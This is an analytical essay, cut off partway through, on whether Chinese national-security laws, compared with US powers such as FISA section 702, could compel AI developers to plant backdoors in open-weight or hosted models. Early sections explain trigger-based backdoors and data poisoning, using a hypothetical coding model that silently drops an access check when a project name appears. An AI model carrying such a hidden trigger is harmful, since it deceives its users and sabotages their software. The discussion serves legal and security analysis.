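# Can a State Force AI Developers to Plant Backdoors? The Argument from Legal Compulsion

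## The argument from legal compulsion

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Many writers on national security infer from it that the Chinese state can also order an AI developer to build a hidden defect into a model. They conclude that anyone who runs a Chinese model may be running one with such a defect. This is an argument from legal compulsion, which is a state's power under its own law to require a company or person to act, with a penalty for refusal. Versions of the argument appear in think-tank papers, corporate lobbying and government orders.

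Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports that Chinese models grew from one percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent at the end of 2025. He writes that the models may be free to use, but the companies behind them remain subject to China's National Intelligence Law and liable to "support, assist, and cooperate" with the state's investigations and intelligence collection. The first of the four threats he lists is "supply chain poisoning". He warns that an organization that builds on a Chinese model without checking it independently inherits whatever is in it, including any "deliberately engineered backdoors".

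Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, makes a stronger claim about refusal. He cites the same law and writes that, faced with a request from the party, "no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse". The phrase "political space" extends the claim beyond statutes and courts to what happens to a company that refuses, even if the law allows it to. But Remler is writing about military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces, and he grants that practical friction slows it down. Giving the army a model under that policy is a different act from sabotaging the copy that a foreigner downloads.

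Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, made the argument more bluntly in a March 2025 submission to the White House, writing that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek "could be compelled by the CCP to manipulate its models to cause harm" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). OpenAI sells access to models that compete with DeepSeek's free ones, and the submission also proposed bans on Chinese models that create security risks.

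### Open weights, backdoors and triggers

A language model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training on enormous amounts of text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models this way in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 percent. Actual use is harder to measure because nobody keeps a central record of what people do with a model after downloading it. Not every Chinese model is open. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed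 export ban* that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights.

A backdoor, which some researchers call a "trojan", is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Suppose a company writes software with a model that produces sound code unless the name of one particular project appears in the files it is working on. When the name appears, the model leaves out the check that stops one user from reading another user's records. An evaluator could run thousands of coding tasks and find nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the project name. A programmer on the project would see normal-looking code with what looks like an ordinary mistake in it.

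The example also shows why flawed code alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code for users who appeared to work for the US government. But according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), the firm says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

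One way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that teach the model the behaviour the poisoner wants. In the coding case, the poisoner would add many samples in which the project name appears alongside code with the missing check. The link is then spread across the model's weights, which no one can read like a line of code. Fedasiuk relies on research by Anthropic and a British government institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters.

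That result doesn't depend on any law. Anyone who can slip documents into a training set can attempt the same thing against an American or a Chinese model, and Fedasiuk himself introduces the problem as "not about China, but about AI as a technology". Legal compulsion would add the cooperation of the developer, who controls all of training and so doesn't need to smuggle anything in.

### Data, flaws and sabotage

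A state with power over an AI developer could demand three things. The first is user data, which means the prompts, files and conversations that customers send to the developer's servers. The second is knowledge of flaws that the developer has found in its own product and not yet fixed or made public. The third is compelled sabotage, which means altering the product to work against its users. Writers on Chinese AI often fail to distinguish between these demands.

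The legal argument applies most directly to user data. Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's hosted V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, which for a start-up may include parts of its private code. The request goes to a server in China, where the authorities can reach it. When officials restrict Chinese AI, they mostly cite Chinese law as a risk to user data. *CFO Directive 2025-01* (2025), from Florida's chief financial officer, quotes Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law, which lets intelligence officers enter restricted premises, question people, and read or collect files. The Czech cyber security agency warned about DeepSeek for a similar reason, which FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, summarizes as a concern that China's security laws coerce firms into handing over data.

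A state with early knowledge of security flaws may not need a backdoor, but this possibility gets less attention. Remler points to a 2021 Chinese regulation that requires companies to report security vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, which he thinks gives state intelligence early access to them. He also cites an American government finding that agents running on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on American models. An intelligence service that knows which instructions work can exploit a model even if its developer built it in good faith.

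Sabotage requires much more of a company than handing over data does. To hand over data, the company copies records it already holds, one customer at a time if necessary, and leaves its product unchanged. To sabotage an open-weight model, its engineers must change the model before release, and every user then receives the same file and can examine it for years. A hosted service is easier to tamper with, because the operator can give one customer a different model and later restore the original. Remler observes that customers have no technical means of verifying that they are using the model they were promised.

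Sources that warn of backdoors or manipulation often cite Chinese law only for other demands, such as access to data. Lehane cites no law in his sentence about compelled manipulation, but in the next he cites Chinese law for demands for user data. Fedasiuk quotes the National Intelligence Law when he introduces the Chinese companies and again when he discusses data collection, but doesn't mention it in his section on poisoning and backdoors. The US Department of Homeland Security argued similarly when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* dates the order to late July 2026, though the department published it only in October. In the extracts in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the department cites Chinese law for the state's access to data that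 companies hold, then adds that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". It supports this with vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but the app is ordinary software between the user and the model, so its flaws aren't evidence about the model's weights.

A duty to "support" intelligence work is broad on its face, and a reader could take it to cover sabotage as well as providing data. But that reading needs an argument from the text of the law, and these writers mostly don't give one.

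The difference matters in practice because a user who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine sends nothing to the developer. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks this settles much of the dispute. She argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that what matters is "who owns and operates" the server, not who made the model. This is a good answer to the worry about data, but it doesn't address sabotage, because a backdoor is part of the downloaded file and works wherever the model runs. Remler makes a related reply, although his examples are built-in political bias and susceptibility to malicious instructions, which also survive the download but don't require anyone to have planted a backdoor.

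### The Australian precedent

Governments first applied this reasoning to telephone networks. In *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, issued on 23 August 2018, the Australian ministers Morrison and Fifield (2018) explained how mobile carriers' security duties applied to upcoming 5G equipment. They said a carrier might fail to protect its network adequately if it used a vendor that another country's government was likely to give "extrajudicial directions" contrary to Australian law. They named no company or country, but the effect was to shut out the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

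The ministers had a technical reason for looking at the vendor instead of the equipment. Older networks kept sensitive functions such as authentication and call routing in a protected core, away from the radios at the edge. In 5G those functions move outward until the distinction between core and edge disappears, and the government had found no combination of technical controls that would sufficiently reduce the risk. If testing cannot show that a product is safe, a government is left to ask who can give orders to its maker. Fedasiuk reasons the same way about AI, writing that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors.

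"Extrajudicial" means outside the courts. The wording covers an instruction that no judge has approved and that may rest on no statute at all, so it is broader than an argument from what Chinese law requires. The difference matters for Huawei's defence, which was that Chinese law gives the government no authority to compel telecommunications firms to install backdoors, and that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, published by an Australian defence think tank, allows that Huawei might be technically right about the law but holds that this doesn't settle the matter. It argues that the recent statutes only write down what was already practice, and that the party places its own interests above the law and can convey its wishes through its secretaries and committees inside the companies.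 This is extra-legal pressure, meaning state influence that rests on no specific legal duty, such as threats to licences, careers, funding or liberty. A proponent who relies on it can be wrong about the statute and still keep the conclusion, but then needs evidence of how the party actually treats companies.

The Australian test is still in force. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *5G Security Guidance* (2025) tells carriers to assess every vendor for exposure to extrajudicial direction, whatever its country of origin, and notes that some exposure may be unavoidable in a global supply chain. Officials narrowed the phrase when they applied it to AI. The 2018 wording was about unauthorised access to a network or interference with it, while the February 2025 federal direction banning DeepSeek from government devices is about DeepSeek's collection of data and the "exposure of that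 data to extrajudicial directions", as quoted in InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

South Australia and Victoria followed the federal ban but later added an exemption. Under the South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025) and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline*, the restrictions do not apply to an open-source language model that an agency runs on its own systems, provided that the entire codebase is available for inspection and the agency has taken suitable precautions. This exemption makes sense if the rule is meant to protect data, but it would be odd if the rule were meant to prevent sabotage, because a backdoor would be in an open-weight model's weights, not in the code that people can read.

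American politicians still use the older, broader comparison. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that November in which two committee chairmen present Chinese AI as a repeat of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap, working equipment spread through small carriers despite an official warning in 2012 and later cost billions of dollars to remove. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a critic of such comparisons, called OpenAI's submission the third iteration of a tiresome trope, after Huawei and TikTok.

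### What the conclusion depends on

Written out in full, the argument needs five things to be true of a given model:

1. The state has the power to make the developer act.
2. The state wants a backdoor in this model.
3. The developer complies.
4. The backdoor works when the state needs it and stays hidden until then.
5. The model reaches a target worth having.

If all five hold, the model can be used as a weapon against some of its users. Proponents usually claim less. Lehane writes of a "potential", Fedasiuk of what models "might contain", and the Department of Homeland Security of what they "may" contain. The mere possibility is hard to deny, but it is little help to someone choosing between two models, who needs to know how likely it is and whether the other model is any safer.

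Most of the published work is about the state's power. The same writers offer evidence that the state wants intelligence and influence in general, but not that it wants to corrupt one particular model out of the dozens available. Remler describes a party eager to see Chinese AI spread abroad because dependence on it brings leverage, and a discovered backdoor would put that at risk. His claim that companies cannot refuse is the strongest statement available on compliance, but sabotage also requires engineers who can do the work competently and keep quiet about it afterwards.

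Fedasiuk writes that a backdoor would be extraordinarily difficult, and perhaps impossible, for security teams to detect if they don't know what they are looking for. The House chairmen say only that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not catch.

A backdoor in a Chinese model would have many potential targets. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House investigation found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has approved and deployed several Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so Chinese weights help write software for companies that may never have chosen a Chinese model. Remler adds that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence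 contractor. But whoever plants a backdoor in an open-weight model has to choose the trigger before release, when nobody yet knows who will download the model.

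## What Chinese law requires of AI developers

Most of the National Intelligence Law's 32 articles deal with the intelligence services, including who directs them, how they recruit and look after their staff, and what happens to officers who abuse their powers. The Standing Committee of China's legislature passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. An amendment in April 2018, part of a package that changed six laws, did not change companies' duties. The amended text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2018), does not mention software or altering a product, so the claim that it obliges a developer to plant a backdoor depends on an interpretation of its general wording.

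### The duty to support intelligence work

Article 7 imposes a duty to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret whatever one learns of that work. The state promises to protect those who help. Article 14 allows the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the armed forces, when they are working in accordance with law, to call on organizations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. The law names nobody other than these agencies to judge what is necessary.

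The Chinese verb *yaoqiu* in Article 14 can mean to request or to demand, so how forceful the article sounds depends partly on the translator. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, translates it as "demand", and China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2020) uses "require". JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, uses a verb closer to "ask for". The difference may not matter to a company when an intelligence officer approaches it in person.

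The law doesn't define "organization" either. A May 2017 draft explicitly listed enterprises, but legislators dropped the list before the final vote. Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing, reads this as a softening, though he doubts it will bring foreign businesses much relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, reads it as a deliberate choice of a word broad enough to cover every kind of organization. The disagreement hardly matters for an AI company based in Beijing or Hangzhou, because the company is an organization on either reading and its Chinese engineers have their own duty as citizens.

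Carlsson thinks the duty also covers foreign firms established in China, though not their parent companies abroad. NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence centre, warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist the intelligence services.

### Powers over files, premises and equipment

Articles 16 and 17 are more concrete. Article 16, which Florida's directive quotes, requires an officer to obtain approval and show credentials before entering premises or questioning people. The officer may then take away files, materials and items. At an AI developer, these could include customer records, training data, a list of unfixed security flaws or a copy of the model's weights.

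Article 17 lets officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment where necessary. Afterwards they must promptly return what they took or restore it to its original state, pay for the use, and compensate the owner for losses. The article might well cover monitoring equipment in a developer's data centre, but it fits compelled sabotage poorly, because nobody can restore an open-weight model to its original state once thousands of people have downloaded it.

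Article 12 fits a backdoor request better. It allows the agencies to form cooperative relationships with individuals and organizations and to commission work from them, and an agency could commission a backdoor like any other skilled work. But Article 12 doesn't oblige anyone to accept. If a developer refused, the agency would have to return to Article 14 and argue that the job counted as necessary support.

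Other articles offer inducements. Article 9 promises commendations and rewards for major contributions to intelligence work, and Article 25 promises compensation to people and organizations that lose property by helping. A developer whose foreign customers left after someone discovered a backdoor might try to claim under Article 25, but no sum seems likely to make up for the loss of an export business.

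### Safeguards and penalties

Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers, and Article 31 makes them liable to punishment if they do. Under Article 27, any person or organization may report an agency that exceeds its powers. Whoever receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate.

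In principle, a developer could therefore treat an order to sabotage its own product as unlawful, refuse it and complain. But Article 27 doesn't specify which body hears the complaint. Tanner suspects that companies may be limited to complaining to the agencies themselves, and he finds no procedure for suspending a demand while someone decides whether it is proper. A developer that has to comply before it can complain gains nothing from the complaint if the altered model is already public.

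The law's penalties are milder and narrower than its reputation suggests. Article 28 applies to people who obstruct the intelligence agencies in their lawful work. The agency can recommend that their employer discipline them, or the police or state security can warn them or detain them for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, they can be prosecuted. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. No article sets a penalty for simply failing to support, assist or cooperate.

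A refusal might still count as obstruction. Tanner points out that the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from a mere failure to help, so officers would judge whether an engineer who said no had obstructed them. The penalty can be heavier under Article 277 of the Criminal Law, which allows up to three years in prison for deliberately obstructing state security officers in their lawful duties, even without violence or threats, if the consequences are serious.

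The secrecy duty is much less ambiguous than the duty to help. A developer that planted a backdoor on state orders would commit an offence by admitting it. Foreign customers can therefore learn very little from a Chinese company's assurance that nobody has ever asked it to plant one, because it would have to give the same assurance if somebody had.

### Whether a backdoor counts as support

Article 7 requires companies to support "national intelligence work", but the law never defines the term. The broad and narrow readings of Article 7 differ mainly over which other article to use in place of a definition.

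Tanner starts from Article 2, under which intelligence work informs major state decisions, helps to prevent threats to national security, and protects the political system, territorial integrity, public welfare, sustainable development and the state's "other major interests". He concludes that almost any subject, whether military, economic or cultural, could fall within intelligence work. Article 10 permits the agencies to use "necessary" means, methods and channels inside and outside China. A lawyer for the state could use these articles to argue for a backdoor. In that argument, an agency needs information from a foreign network, regards a tampered coding model as a necessary means of getting it, and calls on the developer for the necessary support. Each step uses the statute's own words, and no article expressly rules out the result.

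Tanner doesn't go that far. He argues that the law moved China's security legislation from "defense" to "offense" by creating duties to help gather intelligence, where earlier laws had mostly dealt with catching spies. His examples are access, information and technical support. He comes closest to sabotage when he describes a corporate security specialist's worry that officers might turn up at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation.

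Other broad readings have even less to do with products. In the Strategist's 2018 article on Huawei, Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania rely less on any single provision than on the combined ambiguity of the security laws, which lets the authorities decide what they need. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in January 2019 that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups, but this leaves open what they must do to help. People who cite the firm tend to omit its caveat that it had worked from an English version, using principles of public international law, and had not tried to interpret the statute as Chinese domestic law.

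Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs the translation site China Law Translate, defended a narrow reading in 2024. He starts from Article 11, which he considers the best indication of what intelligence work means. It directs the agencies to collect information about acts that endanger China's security or interests, in order to prevent, stop or punish them. The article covers acts that foreigners commit, direct or fund, or in which they collude with people in China. Daum doubts that the legislature meant Article 7 to require active participation even in collecting or sharing information. He adds that the phrase "in accordance with law" brings in limits from other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. If he is right about information, an order to corrupt a product is well outside what Article 7 requires.

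Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, made a similar argument in the Financial Times, writing that Article 7 doesn't authorize pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work has to be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that his piece was part of a party effort to defend the law abroad, and recalled the bloody history of asking ordinary Chinese citizens to protect the nation from unspecified threats. The reply gives a reason to distrust the people who apply the law, but it doesn't answer Gu's reading of the text.

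Even if the narrow reading is right and intelligence work concerns only threats to China, officials can see threats in many places. Carlsson notes that rules issued in December 2017 under the Counterespionage Law cover fabricating or distorting facts in ways that could harm state security, and that Chinese spokespeople have used such language about foreign descriptions of China's human rights record. A newspaper or a university could then be a proper target of "defensive" intelligence. Article 5 also directs the agencies to carry out intelligence "operations" as well as intelligence work, without defining either.

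The text seems to cover some kinds of backdoor more clearly than others. A coding model that leaves a security flaw in a foreign ministry's software would give the agencies a way to collect information, which is the subject of Articles 2, 10 and 11. Lehane's warning of models manipulated "to cause harm" could also describe a model that gives a foreign army bad answers in a crisis, but that model would collect nothing, so the law would apply only on a very broad reading of "operations" or "other major interests". The statute therefore offers moderate support for compelled espionage through a product and weak support for compelled disruption, and in both cases the support comes from its vague wording.

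Some writers cite Article 7 without interpreting it. Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) cites it as a prohibition on withholding data from the intelligence agencies. Article 7 doesn't mention data or withholding, so this is a claim about Chinese practice.

### The legal opinion for Huawei

Lawyers have argued about backdoors in most detail in the case of Huawei. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, describes a 37-page legal opinion that Huawei commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, and submitted to the American telecommunications regulator in May 2018. Huawei based its defence on this opinion, arguing that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors.

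The defence is correct that no Chinese law mentions backdoors. But Lester Ross, a partner in the Beijing office of the American firm WilmerHale, called the argument "disingenuous" because it leaves out the general duty to cooperate with intelligence work. Zhong Lun answered that this duty doesn't extend to "malicious activities", which would breach the privacy that China's constitution protects. That offers little reassurance to a foreign user, because Article 40 of the constitution protects the privacy of Chinese citizens' correspondence and makes an exception for the needs of state security.

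Zhong Lun also relied on the safeguards for companies' legitimate interests. Yang asked a partner at another Chinese law firm what would happen if Huawei refused an order and tried to invoke them. The partner, who spoke anonymously, knew of no such case and said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun's spokesperson replied that such cases are rare, so it is normal that there is no published precedent. Both may be right, but neither cited a judgment in which the safeguards had protected a company.

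The opinion's argument about territory matters less for AI than it did for telephone networks. Zhong Lun held that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China fall outside the law's territorial jurisdiction. Carlsson disagrees and thinks the duty can cover a whole Chinese corporate group, whose parent could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. This dispute mattered in practice for Huawei because its staff abroad ran and repaired equipment. A Chinese developer that trains its model in China would also alter it there, and only the download would happen abroad.

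Zhong Lun also claimed that the authorities may demand help with counterterrorism and counterespionage only for clear and specific purposes. Yang replies that China has stretched the concept of national security to cover investigations of charity workers and of Chinese nationals employed by foreign media.

Huawei also relied on a review by Clifford Chance, a large London law firm. Donald Clarke, a professor of Chinese law at George Washington University, read the unpublished review and, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, found that it generally agreed with Zhong Lun. But Clifford Chance told Yang that it was "not authorised to advise on PRC law". *Lawfare by proxy*, from the Czech China research project Sinopsis, quotes a disclaimer in the review that it should not be read as a legal opinion on the application of Chinese law. Huawei's promotional material in Poland nevertheless presented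 it as one of several "independent legal opinions". Sinopsis also notes that Zhong Lun's founding and managing partner was a deputy party secretary. His party post illustrates how hard it is to find a Chinese lawyer who could safely have written the opposite, but it doesn't make the opinion wrong.

Jacques deLisle, a specialist in Chinese law at the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that, according to Clarke, largely backed Huawei's position. The American regulator, the FCC, sided with the critics. In June 2020 it found Huawei "highly susceptible to influence and coercion" by the Chinese government, military and intelligence agencies (FCC 2020).

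Clarke published the fullest reply to Zhong Lun in March 2019. According to the blog post *Huawei* (2019), he objected that the opinion covered demands from the central government but not those that provincial and local authorities might make of a company. His deeper objection was that it addressed the wrong question. He said the government can apply "a whole variety of pressures" well beyond criminal prosecution, and called China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power".

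Clarke argues that it doesn't much matter whether the law requires backdoors, and he doesn't show that it does. This reply is therefore as awkward for people who quote Article 7 as proof of the danger as it is for Huawei.

### Specific duties in other Chinese laws

Several other Chinese security laws impose duties like the one in Article 7. The 2015 National Security Law, translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), is the most general. According to WireScreen, a business data company, it obliges people and organizations to give state security agencies "necessary support and assistance", to keep any state secrets they learn confidential, and to perform other duties set by laws and regulations. Article 8 of the Counterespionage Law, in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), creates a similar duty to support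 counterespionage work. Another article of that law forbids people to refuse state security officers who are collecting evidence of spying.

Other laws are more specific about what a company must do. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when they protect national security or investigate crimes. "Technical support" is closer to engineering work than anything in the National Intelligence Law. However, the duty applies to a developer as the operator of a chat service or a paid interface, and a developer doesn't operate the networks on which other people run its downloaded weights. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, effective January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, describes new language on state support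 for AI as the most notable change.

The Counterterrorism Law goes furthest. It requires telecommunications and internet companies to provide "technical interfaces" and decryption to help the authorities prevent and investigate terrorism. A company may have to build such an interface, so the law can oblige firms to shape a product around the state's needs. But it covers only these kinds of company and only this purpose.

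| Demand on a developer | Most specific legal basis | Stated penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored data | Data Security Law, Article 35 | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, plus fines for responsible staff |
| Give access to premises, files and items | National Intelligence Law, Article 16 | Up to 15 days' detention, if the refusal counts as obstruction |
| Provide an interface or decryption in terrorism cases | Counterterrorism Law, Article 18 | Fines, with detention of staff in serious cases |
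| Alter a model to work against foreign users | No specific provision, only the general duties to assist | Up to 15 days' detention, if the refusal counts as obstruction |

When the legislature wanted data or technical access, it wrote an explicit duty into law and usually set a penalty for refusal. It has written no such duty to commit sabotage. This supports Daum's side of the dispute, but not decisively. Chinese statutes are often deliberately vague, and Tanner notes that officials fill in the details later with implementing rules and party directives, which they may keep secret.

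Huawei's side also relied on a provision of the Cybersecurity Law that forbids providers of network products and services from installing malicious programs. The law also requires them to fix flaws they discover, tell users and report to the authorities. A developer ordered to plant a backdoor could reply that obeying would break Chinese law.

The ban offers limited protection to foreign users of an AI model. The Cybersecurity Law governs networks within mainland China, so a customer in Germany may have no claim under it. A lawyer could also dispute whether a backdoor in a model's weights is a "program" at all, because it is a learned association rather than a separate piece of code. Most importantly, the Chinese state enforces the ban. The ban can deter a dishonest employee or a company acting on its own initiative, but it would protect a developer from a state order only if some court were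 willing to enforce it against a security agency.

Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, offered another assurance in March 2019, when he said that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" when they are abroad. Planting a backdoor would break the law in most of the countries where people use Chinese models. But a vice-minister's description of policy gives a company no legal basis for refusing an officer who orders it to plant one.

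### Public rules that already change models

The Chinese state openly tells AI developers how their models should behave. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies put into force in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent prohibited output, including violence, pornography, false information and content that incites people to subvert state power or overturn the socialist system.

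The rules apply at every stage of a model's development and use. A developer must use training data and base models from lawful sources, write clear instructions for the workers who label examples, and check samples of their work. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the developer must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. When it finds that the model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, report the matter and correct the problem. The measures list further training of the model as one way to correct it. During an inspection, the developer must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how workers labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must also give the inspectors technical and data support.

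A Chinese regulator can therefore already get a developer to change a model's weights. This also means that the officials who supervise AI have contacts with the people who train the models and know something about how training works. An intelligence agency that wanted to alter a model secretly could draw on those contacts and that knowledge.

Still, the rule behind a model's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is public, and a user can discover the refusal by asking about the massacre. The refusal resembles a backdoor only in that a particular subject triggers it. The measures don't authorize secret behaviour, and they exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China, so they don't directly govern the release of weights to foreigners. But they still affect foreign users when a company trains one model for both markets.

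Developers take public rules seriously, though they don't always obey them. China Law & Practice's *Dispute Resolution* reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba had disabled customized AI agents ahead of new rules on humanlike AI. In October, China Law & Practice reported that a regulator had fined technology companies over the labelling of AI-generated content and the illegal collection of personal information. In both cases, the companies knew the rule and could ask a lawyer about it. An order to sabotage foreign customers would come with no published standard, and the company couldn't easily show the order to anyone.

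### Pressure without a statute

Daum, Clarke and Carlsson read the law differently but agree that a company would find it hard to refuse the state. Daum, who gives Article 7 the narrowest meaning, accepts that a direct request from the police or a security agency would be hard to resist meaningfully. According to the title of his article, the content of the law "doesn't matter". Carlsson writes that legal protection is limited in a system where the courts are part of the party-state, and that refusing is difficult because of power relations and custom, not statute. In her view, the 2017 law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens.

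Lawyers offer little more protection than courts. Tanner cites 2016 regulations that punish Chinese lawyers and law firms for statements or actions the authorities consider a threat to national security. A lawyer who advised a developer to resist an intelligence agency would risk punishment. Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong partner at the British firm Pinsent Masons, told Yang that a company that refuses the state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister".

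If this is right, the National Intelligence Law is weaker evidence than the people who quote it suppose, because the Chinese state could pressure a company just as well without it. The law review article *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (2025) examines why China makes formal national security laws on matters such as exports and investment when it could take the same measures without them. It concludes from interviews that lawmaking serves as a signal. The case for compulsion would then have to rest on extra-legal pressure, which the state can apply in several ways.

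Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate inside them, and the party's rules call for a branch wherever there are three or more party members. In a large technology company, the party secretary may also be a senior manager. The Jamestown Foundation reports that users of ByteDance's services can send complaints about content directly to the internet police, and that the company's party secretary wanted to work in a similar way with most other government agencies. A party committee gives the authorities a trusted person they can approach discreetly, but they would still need the engineers to control a training run.

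**State shareholdings.** Government-backed funds have bought stakes of around one percent in subsidiaries of several internet companies, including ByteDance's main Chinese unit in 2021. These "golden shares" can come with a board seat and a say over content, which gives the state more influence than the size of the stake suggests. They make it difficult to hide a major decision from the state, but a publicly known board seat also makes the state an obvious suspect if someone finds a backdoor.

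**Licences and approvals.** A developer that fails to complete the required assessment and filing can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials can delay an application without mentioning intelligence work. They also have growing control over foreign business. Chinese export controls already prevent the sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm without government approval, and China Law & Practice reported in October 2026 that China would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, including AI and chips. The power to withhold approval is probably the state's strongest means of pressuring a company that earns most of its money at home, since the state can apply it slowly and stop once the company complies.

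**Exit bans.** The Counterespionage Law allows the state security ministry to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if it believes they might endanger national security or seriously damage national interests while abroad. A ban would severely penalize a founder who raises money overseas or a researcher who attends foreign conferences, even if the company suffered no penalty. Moving abroad first may not remove the exposure. Carlsson notes that people outside China, including non-citizens, can remain exposed through relatives or property in China.

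A company facing any of these might never receive a written order. It would then have nothing to challenge in court or show a foreign customer, and an official who wanted its help would have no reason to mention Article 7.

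## What United States law can compel

No American statute matches China's Article 7, which places a general duty on companies to support intelligence work. The US government has separate powers, each with its own wording and procedure, so a developer ordered to plant a backdoor and keep silent could ask which power the order came under. None of these powers mentions backdoors, so whether any of them could compel one depends, as in China, on how much general words such as "assistance" cover. But American companies have disputed these words with the government in court several times, and some of the rulings are public.

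### Section 702 and national security letters

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act comes closest to authorizing secret orders for technical help. Congress enacted it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, usually after hearing only from the government. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send written directives to companies. The companies must provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection and keep it secret. The government pays for the help, and nobody can sue a company for giving it. A company may ask the court to set a directive aside. If it doesn't comply, the government may seek a court order, and disobeying that order is punishable as contempt.

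"Assistance" could include engineering work. In 2017, officials told Senator Ron Wyden that they didn't need the court's advance approval for a particular technical demand. They added that they had not so far asked the court to make a company alter the encryption in its product. This leaves open the possibility that they asked a company directly and it complied quietly, without bringing the question before a judge.

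The rest of section 702's wording is harder to apply to backdoors. The assistance has to serve an "acquisition", which means collecting a foreign target's communications. A directive could probably make an AI company hand over a foreign customer's chats. On an aggressive reading, it might make the company alter its hosted model to draw information out of that one customer. The section is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because the developer has no access to what users type and the altered file would also reach Americans, whom the government may not target under section 702. A backdoor that made the model write insecure code wouldn't collect anything by itself. It would make a later break-in easier, but no public ruling extends section 702 to that kind of assistance.

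Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider". In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. It did so after the surveillance courts ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old definition. The new definition probably covers many of the companies that host AI models for others, but the amendment did not change what kind of help the government may demand.

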